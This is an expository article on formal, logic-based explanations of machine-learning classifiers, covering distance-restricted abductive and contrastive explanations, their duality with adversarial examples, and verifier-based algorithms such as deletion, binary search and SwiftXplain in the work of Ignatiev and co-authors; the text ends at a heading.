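# Distance-restricted explanations and local robustness in the work of Alexey Ignatiev and co-authors

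## Formal explanations and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a loan application to "approve" or "decline", or an image of a handwritten digit to one of the numerals from 0 to 9. Classifiers produced by machine learning, especially neural networks, are usually too complicated for people to see why an input got its class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply the reasons. Most of its methods are heuristic, but a smaller branch, formal or logic-based explainable AI, treats the classifier as a mathematical function and looks for features of the input that provably force the class, whatever values the other features take. Distance-restricted explanations, a variant that dates from 2023, give the same kind of guarantee, but only for inputs close to the one being explained.

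Alexey Ignatiev, an associate professor at Monash University in Melbourne, came to the subject from work on satisfiability solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Joao Marques-Silva, of ICREA and the University of Lleida in Spain, has co-authored papers with him since 2013. In *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020), Ignatiev argues that the logic-based approach is necessary if people are to trust explanations.

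The argument starts from a failure that is easy to picture. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, tell a fictional story of two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank approves one and declines the other, and its software gives both the same reason: an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. A reason that fits both outcomes explains neither. Heuristic explainers such as LIME, SHAP and Anchors have no safeguard against this, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite earlier experiments in which clashes of this kind turned up with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models. A formal explanation excludes them by construction. If certain feature values provably force an approval, no declined applicant can share those values. (The guarantee concerns the classifier only, of course. The bank's lending policy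 may still be a bad one.)

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

A classifier has m features, which make up the set F = {1, …, m}. Each feature i is one component of the input, such as a pixel, and takes values from a domain Dᵢ. The feature space 𝔽 = D₁ × … × Dₘ contains every possible combination of values. The classifier is a function κ that maps each point of 𝔽 to one class. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v is an input and c = κ(v) is the class it receives.

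Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a small example of a classifier with three real-valued features. The class is 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The instance v = (1, 1, 1) gets class 1 because 0 < 1 < 2 and 4 ≥ 2.

An abductive explanation (AXp) answers the question "why this class?". A set of features X suffices for the class if every input that agrees with v on X gets the class c:

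∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c

Any set X that meets this condition is a weak abductive explanation, though it may contain unnecessary features. An abductive explanation is a weak abductive explanation that is subset-minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any feature is removed. It may not be the smallest explanation, since a smaller set with different features may also suffice.

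In the example, the full set {1, 2, 3} is trivially sufficient because it leaves no feature free. No feature can be removed from it. If x₁ is free, setting x₁ = 3 changes the class to 0. If x₂ is free, setting x₂ = 4 does the same, because x₂ + x₃ is then 5 and 4x₁ is only 4. Feature x₃ plays the same role in the rule as x₂, so it cannot be removed either. Smaller sets also fail, because freeing more features only adds inputs that could break the guarantee. The only abductive explanation is therefore {1, 2, 3}, which is correct but gives the user no information beyond the fact that every feature matters.

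A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers the question "why not some other class?". A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if changing those features alone can change the class:

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ F \ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

Such a set is a contrastive explanation if it is also subset-minimal. The example has three contrastive explanations, {1}, {2} and {3}, because changing any one feature alone can flip the class.

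A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. Building on Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems, Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Suppose X suffices for the class and Y can change it, but X and Y have no feature in common. Then some input differs from v only inside Y, so it agrees with v on X, yet it gets another class. This contradicts the sufficiency of X, so X must hit every Y. Conversely, suppose X hits every contrastive explanation but does not suffice. Then some input agrees with v on X and gets another class. The features on which it differs from v contain a contrastive explanation that X does not hit, which contradicts the assumption.

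In the running example, an abductive explanation has to contain at least one feature from each of the contrastive explanations {1}, {2} and {3}, so the only one is {1, 2, 3}. Another classifier might take two whole numbers and return class 1 if at least one of them is positive. For the input (3, 2), either number is enough to guarantee class 1, so the abductive explanations are {1} and {2}. The only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}, because both numbers have to change before the class does. The duality is useful in practice because a program that has found some explanations of one kind can use them to search for the other.

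### Neural networks with twenty hidden units

Definitions of this sort are only useful if a computer can check them, and for neural networks the check is hard. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) made the first attempt in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in January 2019. They translated the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The networks consisted of ReLU units, neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a unit whose weighted input is t, the translation, devised by Fischetti and Jo, introduces two non-negative numbers y and s with t = y − s, and a switch z that is either 0 or 1. If z = 1 then y must be zero, and if z = 0 then s must be zero, so y equals the unit's output. Each unit adds one switch, so n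 units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which causes much of the difficulty.

After the translation, the procedure fixes all features at their values in v, then frees them one at a time. Each time, it asks a solver for an input that agrees with v on the features still fixed but gets a different class. If no such input exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the procedure fixes it again. After m queries, the features still fixed form an abductive explanation.

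For networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, tested on twelve standard datasets with 9 to 32 features, this took on average less than a second per explanation and kept 60.5% of the features. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden units that distinguished two handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, whose images have 784 pixels, one explanation took about 53 seconds and kept about 64% of the pixels, or some 500. The solvers for satisfiability modulo theories, a more general logical formalism that the three also tried, did not explain any image within an hour. No solver of either type found a smallest explanation for an image in that time.

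Another difficulty with the images, unrelated to speed, was that the explanation depended on the order in which the procedure freed pixels. An image can have a great many abductive explanations, and the order determines which one the procedure finds. When it freed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation consisted mostly of the bottom of the picture, because by then those pixels were the only ones left to rule out another digit. Ignatiev and colleagues call this logically correct but admit that it may not satisfy users. Starting with the pixels far from the centre gave a different, equally correct explanation.

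Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, finds "no observable improvements" since 2019 in computing unrestricted explanations for neural networks. Faster engines for reasoning about neural networks offered a possible way forward. Ignatiev and his co-authors noted in the AAAI paper that such engines already existed, but did not test them because their procedure needed a solver that could add and remove constraints on the fly. The engines came from research on robustness, which is a different problem.

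### Distance, adversarial examples and verifiers

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a given one but receives a different class. "Close" needs a measure of distance, and the literature uses a family of them, the p-norms. For p ≥ 1 the norm of a vector x is

‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₘ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and the distance between two inputs x and v is ‖x − v‖ₚ. Under l₁ it is the sum of the changes to the individual features, and under l₂ it is ordinary straight-line distance. The limit l∞ records only the largest single change. A separate definition covers l₀, which counts how many features differ and ignores by how much. Moving from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1.5, 1), for instance, covers a distance of 2 under l₀, 1.5 under l₁, about 1.12 under l₂ and 1 under l∞.

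Given a distance ε > 0, an adversarial example for the instance (v, c) exists if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

The ε-ball around v is the set of inputs within distance ε of v, and a classifier is ε-robust at v if the ball contains no adversarial example. The running example is not robust under l₁ with ε = 1, because setting x₁ to either 0 or 2 changes the class and gives an input at distance exactly 1 from v.

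Most attack programs search for adversarial examples by following gradients, and an adversarial example may exist even when they find none. A robustness verifier either proves that the ε-ball contains no adversarial example or finds one. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, in 2017. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) point to the verification contest VNN-COMP as a record of the progress in such tools since then.

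### A duality over the whole input space

Verifiers and formal explainers both analyze which inputs can change the class, so a link between them seems natural. Earlier studies had observed such a link in experiments. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva gave the first proof in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, at NeurIPS in December 2019.

They define an absolute explanation of a class as a subset-minimal set of feature values that guarantees the class for every input with those values. It is not tied to any particular input. A counterexample to the class is a subset-minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other class. Two such sets break each other if they give different values to the same feature. Their theorem is that every absolute explanation of a class and every counterexample to it break each other. Otherwise, a single input could match both sets and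 would have to receive two classes, which is impossible because the classifier is a function. The complete list of explanations is therefore enough to work out the complete list of counterexamples, and vice versa.

A textbook problem about whether to wait for a table in a restaurant illustrates the theorem. Under one set of rules, the answer is always "wait" if the number of patrons is "some" and the expected wait is no more than an hour. The answer is always "do not wait" if the number of patrons is not "some" and prices are high. The two conditions contradict each other on the number of patrons.

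Adversarial examples follow from counterexamples. Choosing the counterexample to a class that is closest to a given input, and setting the features it leaves open to that input's values, gives the nearest input with a different class.

The experiment illustrated this on two MNIST images, a 5 and a 6, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Ignatiev and colleagues let only a small patch vary in each image, 20 pixels for the 5 and 7 for the 6, and held the rest fixed. They chose patches whose pixels should matter. Each pixel of the patch was an explanation by itself, because one pixel of the right colour was enough to keep the class. Each image had a single counterexample, in which every pixel of the patch had the opposite colour. Turning the whole patch white made the network classify the 5 as a 6. The theorem predicts this pattern, and its proof does not depend on the experiment. The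 results are weak evidence about scale, since the method lists explanations one after another and there can be exponentially many.

Huang and Marques-Silva call the 2019 result "not readily applicable" to explaining a single input with a robustness verifier. The theorem relates sets of feature values that hold across the whole space, whereas a user wants an explanation for one input. The 2020 duality between abductive and contrastive explanations covers one input, but it does not include the distance that a verifier's answer always depends on.

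In the running example, with ε = 1 under l₁, a verifier can find (0, 1, 1) or (2, 1, 1), and either point proves that feature 1 can change the class. Changing x₂ alone changes the class only once x₂ exceeds 3, which is more than 2 away from its starting value, so no query about the ball of radius 1 will reveal that feature 2 belongs in the unrestricted explanation. An adversarial example found in the ball remains valid when the distance limit is removed. But an abductive explanation depends on there being no adversarial example, and a verifier's finding that the ball contains none does not carry over to the rest of the space.

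### Who wrote what

Huang and Marques-Silva closed the gap in their 2023 report by redefining an explanation so that it, too, applies only within a distance ε. Ignatiev was not an author of that report. Izza, Huang, Morgado, Planes, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva gave a fuller treatment at the 2024 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning (KR). They describe the core sections of their paper as a substantial extension of preliminary ideas in the 2023 report. They also credit Wu, Wu and Barrett, who had returned to the link between explanations and adversarial examples in 2022 and 2023.

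Nina Narodytska, then at VMware Research, co-wrote both 2019 papers and the 2020 duality result, but not the 2023 report or the KR paper. She and Martin Cooper also co-wrote a 2023 journal article on probabilistic abductive explanations with Izza, Huang, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva. Those explanations involve no ε-ball and instead relax the guarantee by requiring the fixed features to make the class sufficiently probable rather than certain. Work on distance-restricted explanations continued in December 2024 with *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, which covers contrastive explanations and includes a search for the smallest ones.

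## Explanations that hold within a fixed distance of an input

Huang and Marques-Silva left the definitions of an abductive and a contrastive explanation almost as they were. They added one condition, that only inputs within distance ε of v count. A set of features X is a weak distance-restricted abductive explanation (weak dAXp, or dWAXp in formulas) if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: [(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ∧ ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε] → κ(x) = c

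In words, every input that has the same values as v on the features in X, and lies no farther than ε from v, gets class c. A set Y is a weak distance-restricted contrastive explanation (weak dCXp, or dWCXp) if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ F \ Y) ∧ ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

In words, some input within distance ε of v differs from v only on features in Y and gets a different class. A dAXp or dCXp is a weak explanation of the same kind from which no feature can be removed.

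The unrestricted definitions are a special case of the distance-restricted ones. Under l₀, which counts the features that differ, no input can be farther than m from v. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) explain in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that the distance condition is then always true when ε = m, so it drops out of both formulas. The same holds for other norms if every feature has a bounded range, because a large enough ball then covers the whole space.

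### Properties that survive the distance limit

A weak explanation remains a weak explanation when features are added to it. Suppose X is a weak dAXp and X′ contains X. Every input that agrees with v on X′ also agrees with it on X, so the guarantee for X covers that input. Likewise, if Y is a weak dCXp and Y′ contains Y, then the input that changes the class by altering only features in Y also alters only features in Y′. This property, called monotonicity, makes minimality easy to test, because if no single feature can be removed from a weak explanation, no larger set of features can be removed either.

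Every adversarial example yields a weak dCXp. Let x be an adversarial example and D the set of features on which it differs from v. Then x lies in the ball, agrees with v outside D and gets another class, so D is a weak dCXp. Conversely, if D is a weak dCXp, some input in the ball gets another class, and that input is an adversarial example.

Izza and colleagues state the reverse a little too strongly. They take any x in the ball that differs from v on exactly the features in D, and conclude that some adversarial example is at least as close to v as x is. The running example, where the class is 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and v = (1, 1, 1), is a counterexample. Under l₁ with ε = 1, {1} is a weak dCXp and x = (0.9, 1, 1) differs from v only on feature 1, but no input within 0.1 of v changes the class. The conclusion should be only that some adversarial example lies within ε of v, which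 is enough for the duality below.

Hitting set duality also holds for distance-restricted explanations, so the dAXps are the minimal hitting sets of the dCXps. Both halves of the earlier proof use an input whose class differs from that of the original input. The new definitions require this input to lie inside the ball. The guarantee of a weak dAXp therefore applies to it in the first half, and the features on which the two inputs differ form a weak dCXp in the second.

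For the other direction, a weak dCXp must hit every dAXp, by the first half of the proof. Conversely, if a set Y hits every dAXp but is not a weak dCXp, then fixing all the features outside Y guarantees the class within the ball, so those features contain a dAXp. Y misses this dAXp, which is a contradiction.

This argument works for any restriction on the inputs, not just a distance ball, as long as both definitions use the same restriction and v satisfies it. Izza and colleagues point to earlier work on explanations under input constraints or background knowledge, where a similar duality holds.

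If the ball contains no adversarial example, the only dAXp is the empty set. With X = ∅, the first formula reduces to the condition that the classifier is ε-robust at v, which is true by assumption. No other weak dAXp is minimal, since every other set contains the empty set. There is no dCXp. The duality still holds, because the empty set hits every member of an empty collection, and no set can hit the empty set. Izza and Marques-Silva list the empty set as the contrastive explanation too in this case, but this contradicts their own definition, because fixing every feature leaves only the input v, which has class c.

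An empty explanation means that no change of size ε or less, to any combination of features, alters the class. It certifies robustness but does not show that the features are irrelevant, and it is useless as an answer to "why this class?" Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), who present the *VeriX* system for explaining neural networks, treat the empty set as the absence of a valid explanation and conclude that the user needs a larger ε. The search for contrastive explanations in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* stops in this case and reports that ε is too small.

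### The running example as the ball grows

Izza and colleagues work out the running example for ε = 1 under l₁, where {1} is both the only dAXp and the only dCXp. Other values of ε give different explanations, and the thresholds at which they change are easy to derive.

The margin, defined as 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃, equals 2 at v, and the class changes once it falls below zero. (The class also changes if x₁ reaches 0 or 2, but x₁ must move by a full 1 to do so, and lowering x₁ makes the margin negative sooner.) Lowering x₁ reduces the margin by four times the change in x₁, whereas raising x₂ or x₃ reduces it only by the size of the change.

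Under l₁, the absolute changes to all features sum to at most ε. The margin falls most when the entire change is made to x₁, which lowers it by 4ε. This exceeds 2 only if ε > 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the margin is zero, and the rule 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃ still holds. So for ε up to 0.5 there is no adversarial example and the dAXp is empty.

Once ε exceeds 0.5, changing x₁ alone can change the class, so every weak dAXp must contain feature 1. With x₁ fixed, the other features can lower the margin by at most ε, which is not enough to change the class until ε exceeds 2. So {1} is the only dAXp when 0.5 < ε ≤ 2.

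When ε exceeds 2, raising either x₂ or x₃ alone can change the class. Each of the three features is now a dCXp by itself, and the only dAXp is {1, 2, 3}, which is also the unrestricted explanation. Increasing ε further does not change these explanations.

The norm matters as much as the number. Under l∞ every free feature can move by the full ε at once, so freeing all three lowers the margin by up to 6ε, freeing feature 1 and one other by 5ε, and freeing features 2 and 3 by 2ε. Repeating the calculation gives a rather different sequence:

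| ε | dAXps under l₁ | dAXps under l∞ |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | ∅ | ∅ |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | ∅ | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | ∅ | {1}, {2, 3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

For example, at ε = 0.35, the explanation is empty under the l₁ norm, but under the l∞ norm, fixing any one feature is enough.

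### What persists when ε changes

A smaller ball lies inside a larger one with the same centre. A set of features that suffices at a larger ε therefore suffices at every smaller ε as well. For contrastive explanations the direction reverses, since an input that changes the class in the small ball is still there in the large one. As ε grows, weak dAXps can only disappear and weak dCXps can only appear. (A sentence in the KR paper has both kinds growing in number, but the proposition that follows it is correct.)

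However, a minimal explanation for one distance may not be a minimal explanation for a larger or smaller one. Izza and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, each of which takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The class is 0 at the points (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 everywhere else. The input is (1, 1) and the norm is l∞. At ε = 0.5 the only adversarial example is (0.5, 0.5), which changes both features. The only dCXp is therefore {1, 2}, and the dAXps are {1} and {2}, because fixing either feature excludes that example. At ε = 1 the ball also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), each of which changes a single feature. The dCXps are now {1} and {2}, and the only dAXp is {1, 2}. Neither {1} nor {2} is sufficient at ε = 1, and {1, 2} is sufficient but not minimal at ε = 0.5.

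Their other counterexample, with three features, is more awkward for a user. Under l₁, the dAXps are {2} and {1, 3} at ε = 1, but only {1, 3} at ε = 1.5. A user given {2} as the complete reason at the smaller distance would find that feature 2 occurs in no explanation at the larger one, although both answers are correct for their respective distances.

On real data, explanations can be much smaller when the distance is restricted. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports an experiment on a heart disease dataset with neural additive models, which add up the outputs of smaller networks that each see only some of the features. At ε = 0.1, explanations contained on average 29.1% of the features. When each continuous feature could take any value in the range found in the training data, the average rose to 61.2%. For a greedy method in the same experiment, it rose from 27.1%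 to 53.5%, although that method finished on fewer of the 61 inputs. This is one small benchmark, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

### Is a local guarantee enough?

The main objection to this approach is that the guarantee holds only inside the ball. In the running example, {1} is a correct explanation under l₁ with ε = 2. The input (1, 3.5, 1) has the same value of feature 1 but gets class 0. The explanation doesn't cover this input because it lies 2.5 away from v. This brings back some of the problems that formal explanations were supposed to remove. Two loan applicants can share every value in a distance-restricted explanation and still get different decisions, provided that the declined applicant lies outside the ball around the approved one.

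The user also has to choose ε, and the definition provides no basis for preferring one value over another. The user must then decide whether to rescale the features, because otherwise a difference of one year in age counts as much towards the distance as a difference of one dollar in income.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue in reply that their definitions make rigorous the idea of a "local" explanation, which heuristic methods use loosely. They add in a footnote that the choice of ε depends on the coverage the user wants from the explanation, or on the degree of robustness the user wants for the input. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) acknowledges that distance-restricted explanations give up global validity in exchange for a local definition that existing robustness tools can handle.

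The reply about rigour is good. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near an input, but the user does not learn how far from the input that model can be trusted. A dAXp comes with a norm and a radius, and anyone with a complete verifier can check it.

Apart from speed, another reason to limit the distance is that an unrestricted explanation must hold for every possible input, including absurd ones, and may end up containing every feature. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, expected this for most of their text classifiers if words could change without limit. An explanation that guarantees the prediction only when every feature is fixed tells a user little. A distance limit does not always prevent this. For one short film review, their smallest explanation already contained the entire text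 at ε = 0.1.

The reply about coverage is weaker because it works only where somebody knows what size of change matters, such as the noise in a camera or the error of a measuring instrument. Few loan applicants could say what ε = 0.1 should mean for them. In their experiments, Huang and Marques-Silva set ε to 0.05 and 0.1, while Izza and colleagues followed the protocol of Wu and colleagues, with values between 0.003 and 0.15 on handwritten digits. These values are reasonable for comparing programs, but nobody derived them from a coverage that a user had asked for.

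The effect of a fixed ε also varies between inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that any classifier with real-valued features that predicts more than one class has inputs on the boundary between classes whose explanations are non-empty at every ε, however small. In the running example, (0.5, 1, 1) has class 1 with a margin of zero. The slightest decrease in x₁, or increase in x₂ or x₃, changes the class, so the dAXp is {1, 2, 3} for every ε. At ε = 0.1 under l₁, the explanation for this input therefore includes all three features, whereas the explanation for (1, 1, 1) is empty. An explanation is incomplete without its ε and norm. It would also help to report the distance at which it stops being sufficient, which is 2 for {1} in the running example under l₁.

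### Optimal robust explanations and VeriX

The idea of limiting the distance predates the 2023 report. In 2021, La Malfa and colleagues introduced "optimal robust explanations" for neural networks that classify text as positive or negative. The features are words, which the network represents as vectors. A robust explanation is a set of words that guarantees the prediction as long as the vector for each other word stays within a region around its original value. The region can be an ε-ball, or a box around the vectors of the k most similar words. The box is more natural for text because it is based on actual word replacements.

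This differs from a dAXp in two ways. First, the limit applies to each word separately, which is equivalent to a single ball around the text under l∞ but not under l₁ or l₂, where a dAXp limits the combined change across all features. Second, an "optimal" explanation has the lowest total cost, for costs that the user assigns to words. With equal costs it is a smallest explanation, which is a stronger condition than subset-minimality. In the three-feature counterexample at ε = 1, both {2} and {1, 3} are dAXps, but only {2} is smallest.

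La Malfa and colleagues also came close to the theory's account of contrastive explanations. They call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as a director's name in a film review, can alter it. In the later terminology, the protected words then form a weak dCXp. One of their algorithms relies on part of the hitting set duality, namely that for any counterexample, every robust explanation must include at least one of the words it changes.

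The definition in VeriX is closer still. Wu and colleagues start from the definition for text, but work mainly with images and ε-balls. They require that changing the features outside the explanation by at most ε, under l₁, l₂ or l∞, changes the output by at most δ. For classification δ is zero, which makes the condition the same as for a weak dAXp, because features that stay fixed add nothing to the distance. The parameter δ extends the definition to networks that predict a number. Both definitions use the word "optimal", but in VeriX it means only subset-minimal. For each feature in the explanation, VeriX also returns a counterfactual, which is a nearby input with a different prediction. The features that change in a counterfactual form a weak dCXp, though not necessarily a minimal one.

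Later papers use different names for the same notion. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps "optimal robust explanation", *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses "minimal sufficient explanation", and *FAME* (2026) uses "ε-AXp", crediting Huang and Marques-Silva.

Izza and colleagues say that the 2023 report was the first to relate distance-restricted abductive explanations to unrestricted ones, a question that the VeriX papers leave aside. They do not claim to have been the first to define a dAXp. They claim that their own paper contributes a detailed formalization, and properties that make it possible to compute dCXps and to list explanations of both kinds. They do not cite La Malfa and colleagues, whose work somewhat narrows the gap between this paper and earlier research. Their acknowledgments mention that one reviewer and the meta-reviewer considered the paper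 "highly incremental", a judgment with which Izza and colleagues firmly disagree. The criticism has some merit for the definitions and propositions, since the proofs are those of the unrestricted case with a distance restriction added. But the full duality is useful because it lets existing methods for listing unrestricted explanations run on a robustness verifier.

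## Computing the explanations with a robustness verifier

To test whether a set of features X is sufficient within the ball, a program can search for an exception. An exception is an input x that satisfies

(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ∧ ‖x − v‖ₚ ≤ ε ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

Without the condition on X, this is the definition of an adversarial example. The test therefore takes one query to a robustness verifier, with the features in X fixed at their values in v. X is a weak dAXp if the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists, and is not sufficient if the verifier finds one. Under l∞ the ball is a box in which feature i ranges from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, so fixing feature i means shrinking its range to the single value vᵢ.

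Huang and Marques-Silva list three properties that the verifier needs. It must let the explainer fix features. It must be sound, meaning that every adversarial example it reports lies in the ball and gets a different class. It must also be complete, which rules out attack programs that follow gradients. An explainer built on such a program could free a feature that matters, so its answer would carry no guarantee.

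The explainer itself needs no logical encoding of the classifier, whereas the 2018 procedure had to encode every ReLU unit. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the method therefore extends to other models, such as support vector machines, if a suitable verifier exists.

One query can take several solver runs, because the class changes if any rival class overtakes c. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, checks the rivals one at a time, which can take nine runs when the classes are the ten digits. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with the rival that the network scores highest, since it is the most likely to overtake c and the query ends once the solver finds a rival that can.

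### Deletion, one feature at a time

The simplest algorithm is the 2018 procedure with a verifier in place of the solver. It frees the m features one at a time, querying the verifier once for each, and fixes a feature again only if the verifier finds an adversarial example.

In the running example, with v = (1, 1, 1) and ε = 1 under l₁, the three queries go as follows:

1. Free feature 1 and keep 2 and 3 fixed. The verifier finds (0, 1, 1), so feature 1 is fixed again.
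2. Free feature 2 and keep 1 and 3 fixed. Since x₂ can rise only to 2, the margin 4x₁ − x₂ − x₃ stays at 1 or more. There is no adversarial example, and feature 2 stays free.
3. Free feature 3 as well, so that only feature 1 is fixed. The changes to x₂ and x₃ add up to at most 1, so the margin is again at least 1, and feature 3 stays free.

The answer is {1}. A single pass is enough because of monotonicity. Every subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient, so a feature the algorithm had to keep early on cannot become unnecessary later.

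### Timeouts

Checking robustness is computationally hard, and some queries will exceed any practical time limit. Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout as if the verifier had found an adversarial example, so the feature stays in the explanation. The final set may not be minimal, but it is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier proves that doing so is safe. If query 2 above had timed out, the answer would have been {1, 2}, which is a weak dAXp with one unnecessary feature. VeriX+ follows the same rule when its solver returns "unknown".

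*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* says it is unrealistic to assume a complete verifier for large networks, and gives an example with nine features from a breast cancer dataset. Deletion frees features 1 to 5, finds an adversarial example for feature 6, times out on 7, frees 8 and times out on 9. The resulting explanation is {6, 7, 9}, but the verifier has shown only that feature 6 is needed.

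The paper's algorithm, FaVeX, can instead label the features that caused timeouts as "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. In the example, the verifier then searches a larger region and finds adversarial examples for both 8 and 9. The explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}, with only 7 marked as unknown. The user learns more from the labels, but the set is larger than necessary, since the earlier run proved that {6, 7, 9} is sufficient. The adversarial example for feature 8 may also change feature 7, so it does not show that 8 is needed when 7 is fixed.

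### Binary search

Deletion needs m queries even when the explanation contains a single feature. Izza and colleagues therefore use dichotomic search, a form of binary search that Hemery and colleagues used for constraint problems in 2006.

The algorithm keeps a set S of features already in the explanation and an ordered list W of undecided features, which together are always sufficient. When the algorithm fixes S and only the first t features of W, the verifier's result can change only once as t grows, from "adversarial example" to "none", because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Binary search finds the feature at which the result changes, called the transition feature. This feature must join S because removing it from the fixed set would make that set insufficient. The algorithm then frees everything after it in the list and repeats the search on the features before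 it, stopping when S is sufficient by itself.

In the running example, the algorithm first fixes {1}, and the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists. The algorithm then fixes no features, and the verifier finds an adversarial example. Feature 1 is therefore the transition feature. No feature precedes it in the list, so the search ends after two queries.

Each round takes about log₂ m queries and adds one feature to the explanation. If the largest dAXp has k features, the total is O(k log m). Binary search should therefore beat deletion when k log₂ m is less than m, or

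k < m / log₂ m

For an MNIST image, m = 784 and log₂ m is about 9.6, so the break-even point is about 82 pixels, or a tenth of the image. This rough estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because later rounds take less work as the list gets shorter.

Izza and colleagues note that abductive explanations often contain up to 65–75% of the features, in which case binary search is unlikely to help. They hope for better results with distance-restricted explanations, some of which contain only about 15% of the features. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, however, 15% is 118 pixels, which is still above the estimated break-even point of 82. In the extended version of their paper, they report that binary search used 1,104 queries on average for explanations of 177 out of 784 pixels, and 3,088 for explanations of 448 out of 1,024, or between six and seven queries per pixel in the explanation. At that rate, the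 break-even point for an MNIST image would be nearer 120 pixels than 82. Binary search needed more queries than deletion on all four networks where it finished.

Other algorithms also test features in batches. VeriX+ tries to free half of the list at once, and splits that half further if this fails. It returns the same explanation as deletion and needs only about 1.5m queries in the worst case. FaVeX works similarly, but switches permanently to single features once the verifier fails on a batch of one, because large batches of unnecessary features are rare after that. QuickXplain, an older algorithm that Huang and Marques-Silva adapted, minimizes one half of the list while the other half stays fixed, and then minimizes the other half.

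### SwiftXplain

Deletion and binary search both have to wait for one answer before they can choose the next query. SwiftXplain, the main algorithm of the KR paper, runs q queries in parallel on q processors. It begins with a parallel version of binary search:

1. Divide the list W into q chunks of roughly equal length. The first processor fixes S and the first chunk, the second fixes S and the first two chunks, and so on.
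2. Run all q queries at once. If one of them proves that there is no adversarial example, cancel those that fix more features, since their answer must be the same. If one finds an adversarial example, cancel those that fix fewer.
3. Find the chunk in which the answer flips and divide it in the same way, until a single transition feature remains. Add this feature to S, free everything after it, and start again on the features before it.

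With 60 processors and 784 pixels, the first round narrows the search to about 13 pixels and the second to one. Ordinary binary search needs about ten successive queries to do the same. With a processor for every feature, one round would be enough, and the number of rounds would grow only with k.

Even so, the search adds only one feature to the explanation at a time, which is slow if most of the remaining features are needed. The feature disjunction check handles this case by testing the last q features in W, which form a set T, in parallel. Each processor frees a different feature i from T and keeps the rest of S and W fixed. If all q queries find adversarial examples, the algorithm moves all of T into S at once.

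This step is valid because of monotonicity. Suppose that some sufficient set X inside S ∪ W does not contain a feature i from T. Then X lies inside (S ∪ W) \ {i}, so (S ∪ W) \ {i} is also sufficient. This contradicts the adversarial example that the verifier found with (S ∪ W) \ {i} fixed. So every sufficient set inside S ∪ W contains all the features in T.

If some queries find no adversarial example, the algorithm picks one of the corresponding features at random and frees only that one, because freeing them all could leave a set that is not sufficient. In the running example, under l∞ with ε = 1.5, the dAXps are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The algorithm can free feature 2 or feature 3, but not both, because {1} is not sufficient.

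When only some queries in a round find an adversarial example, the printed algorithm leaves the features those queries tested in W and may test them again. It could instead add them to S immediately, because the proof covers each feature separately.

A threshold δ between 0 and 1 determines when the check takes over. Once W contains fewer than δm features, the algorithm uses only the check, and it never returns to binary search because W can only shrink. A high δ suits large explanations, since one successful check fixes up to q features. For small explanations a low δ is better, because a failed check frees only one feature, while binary search can free hundreds. Izza and colleagues set δ to 0.75. In their detailed results, the disjunction check accounts for all but one of the parallel rounds on every network. A successful check fixed about 11 features on average, although 60 cores were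 available.

### Feature order

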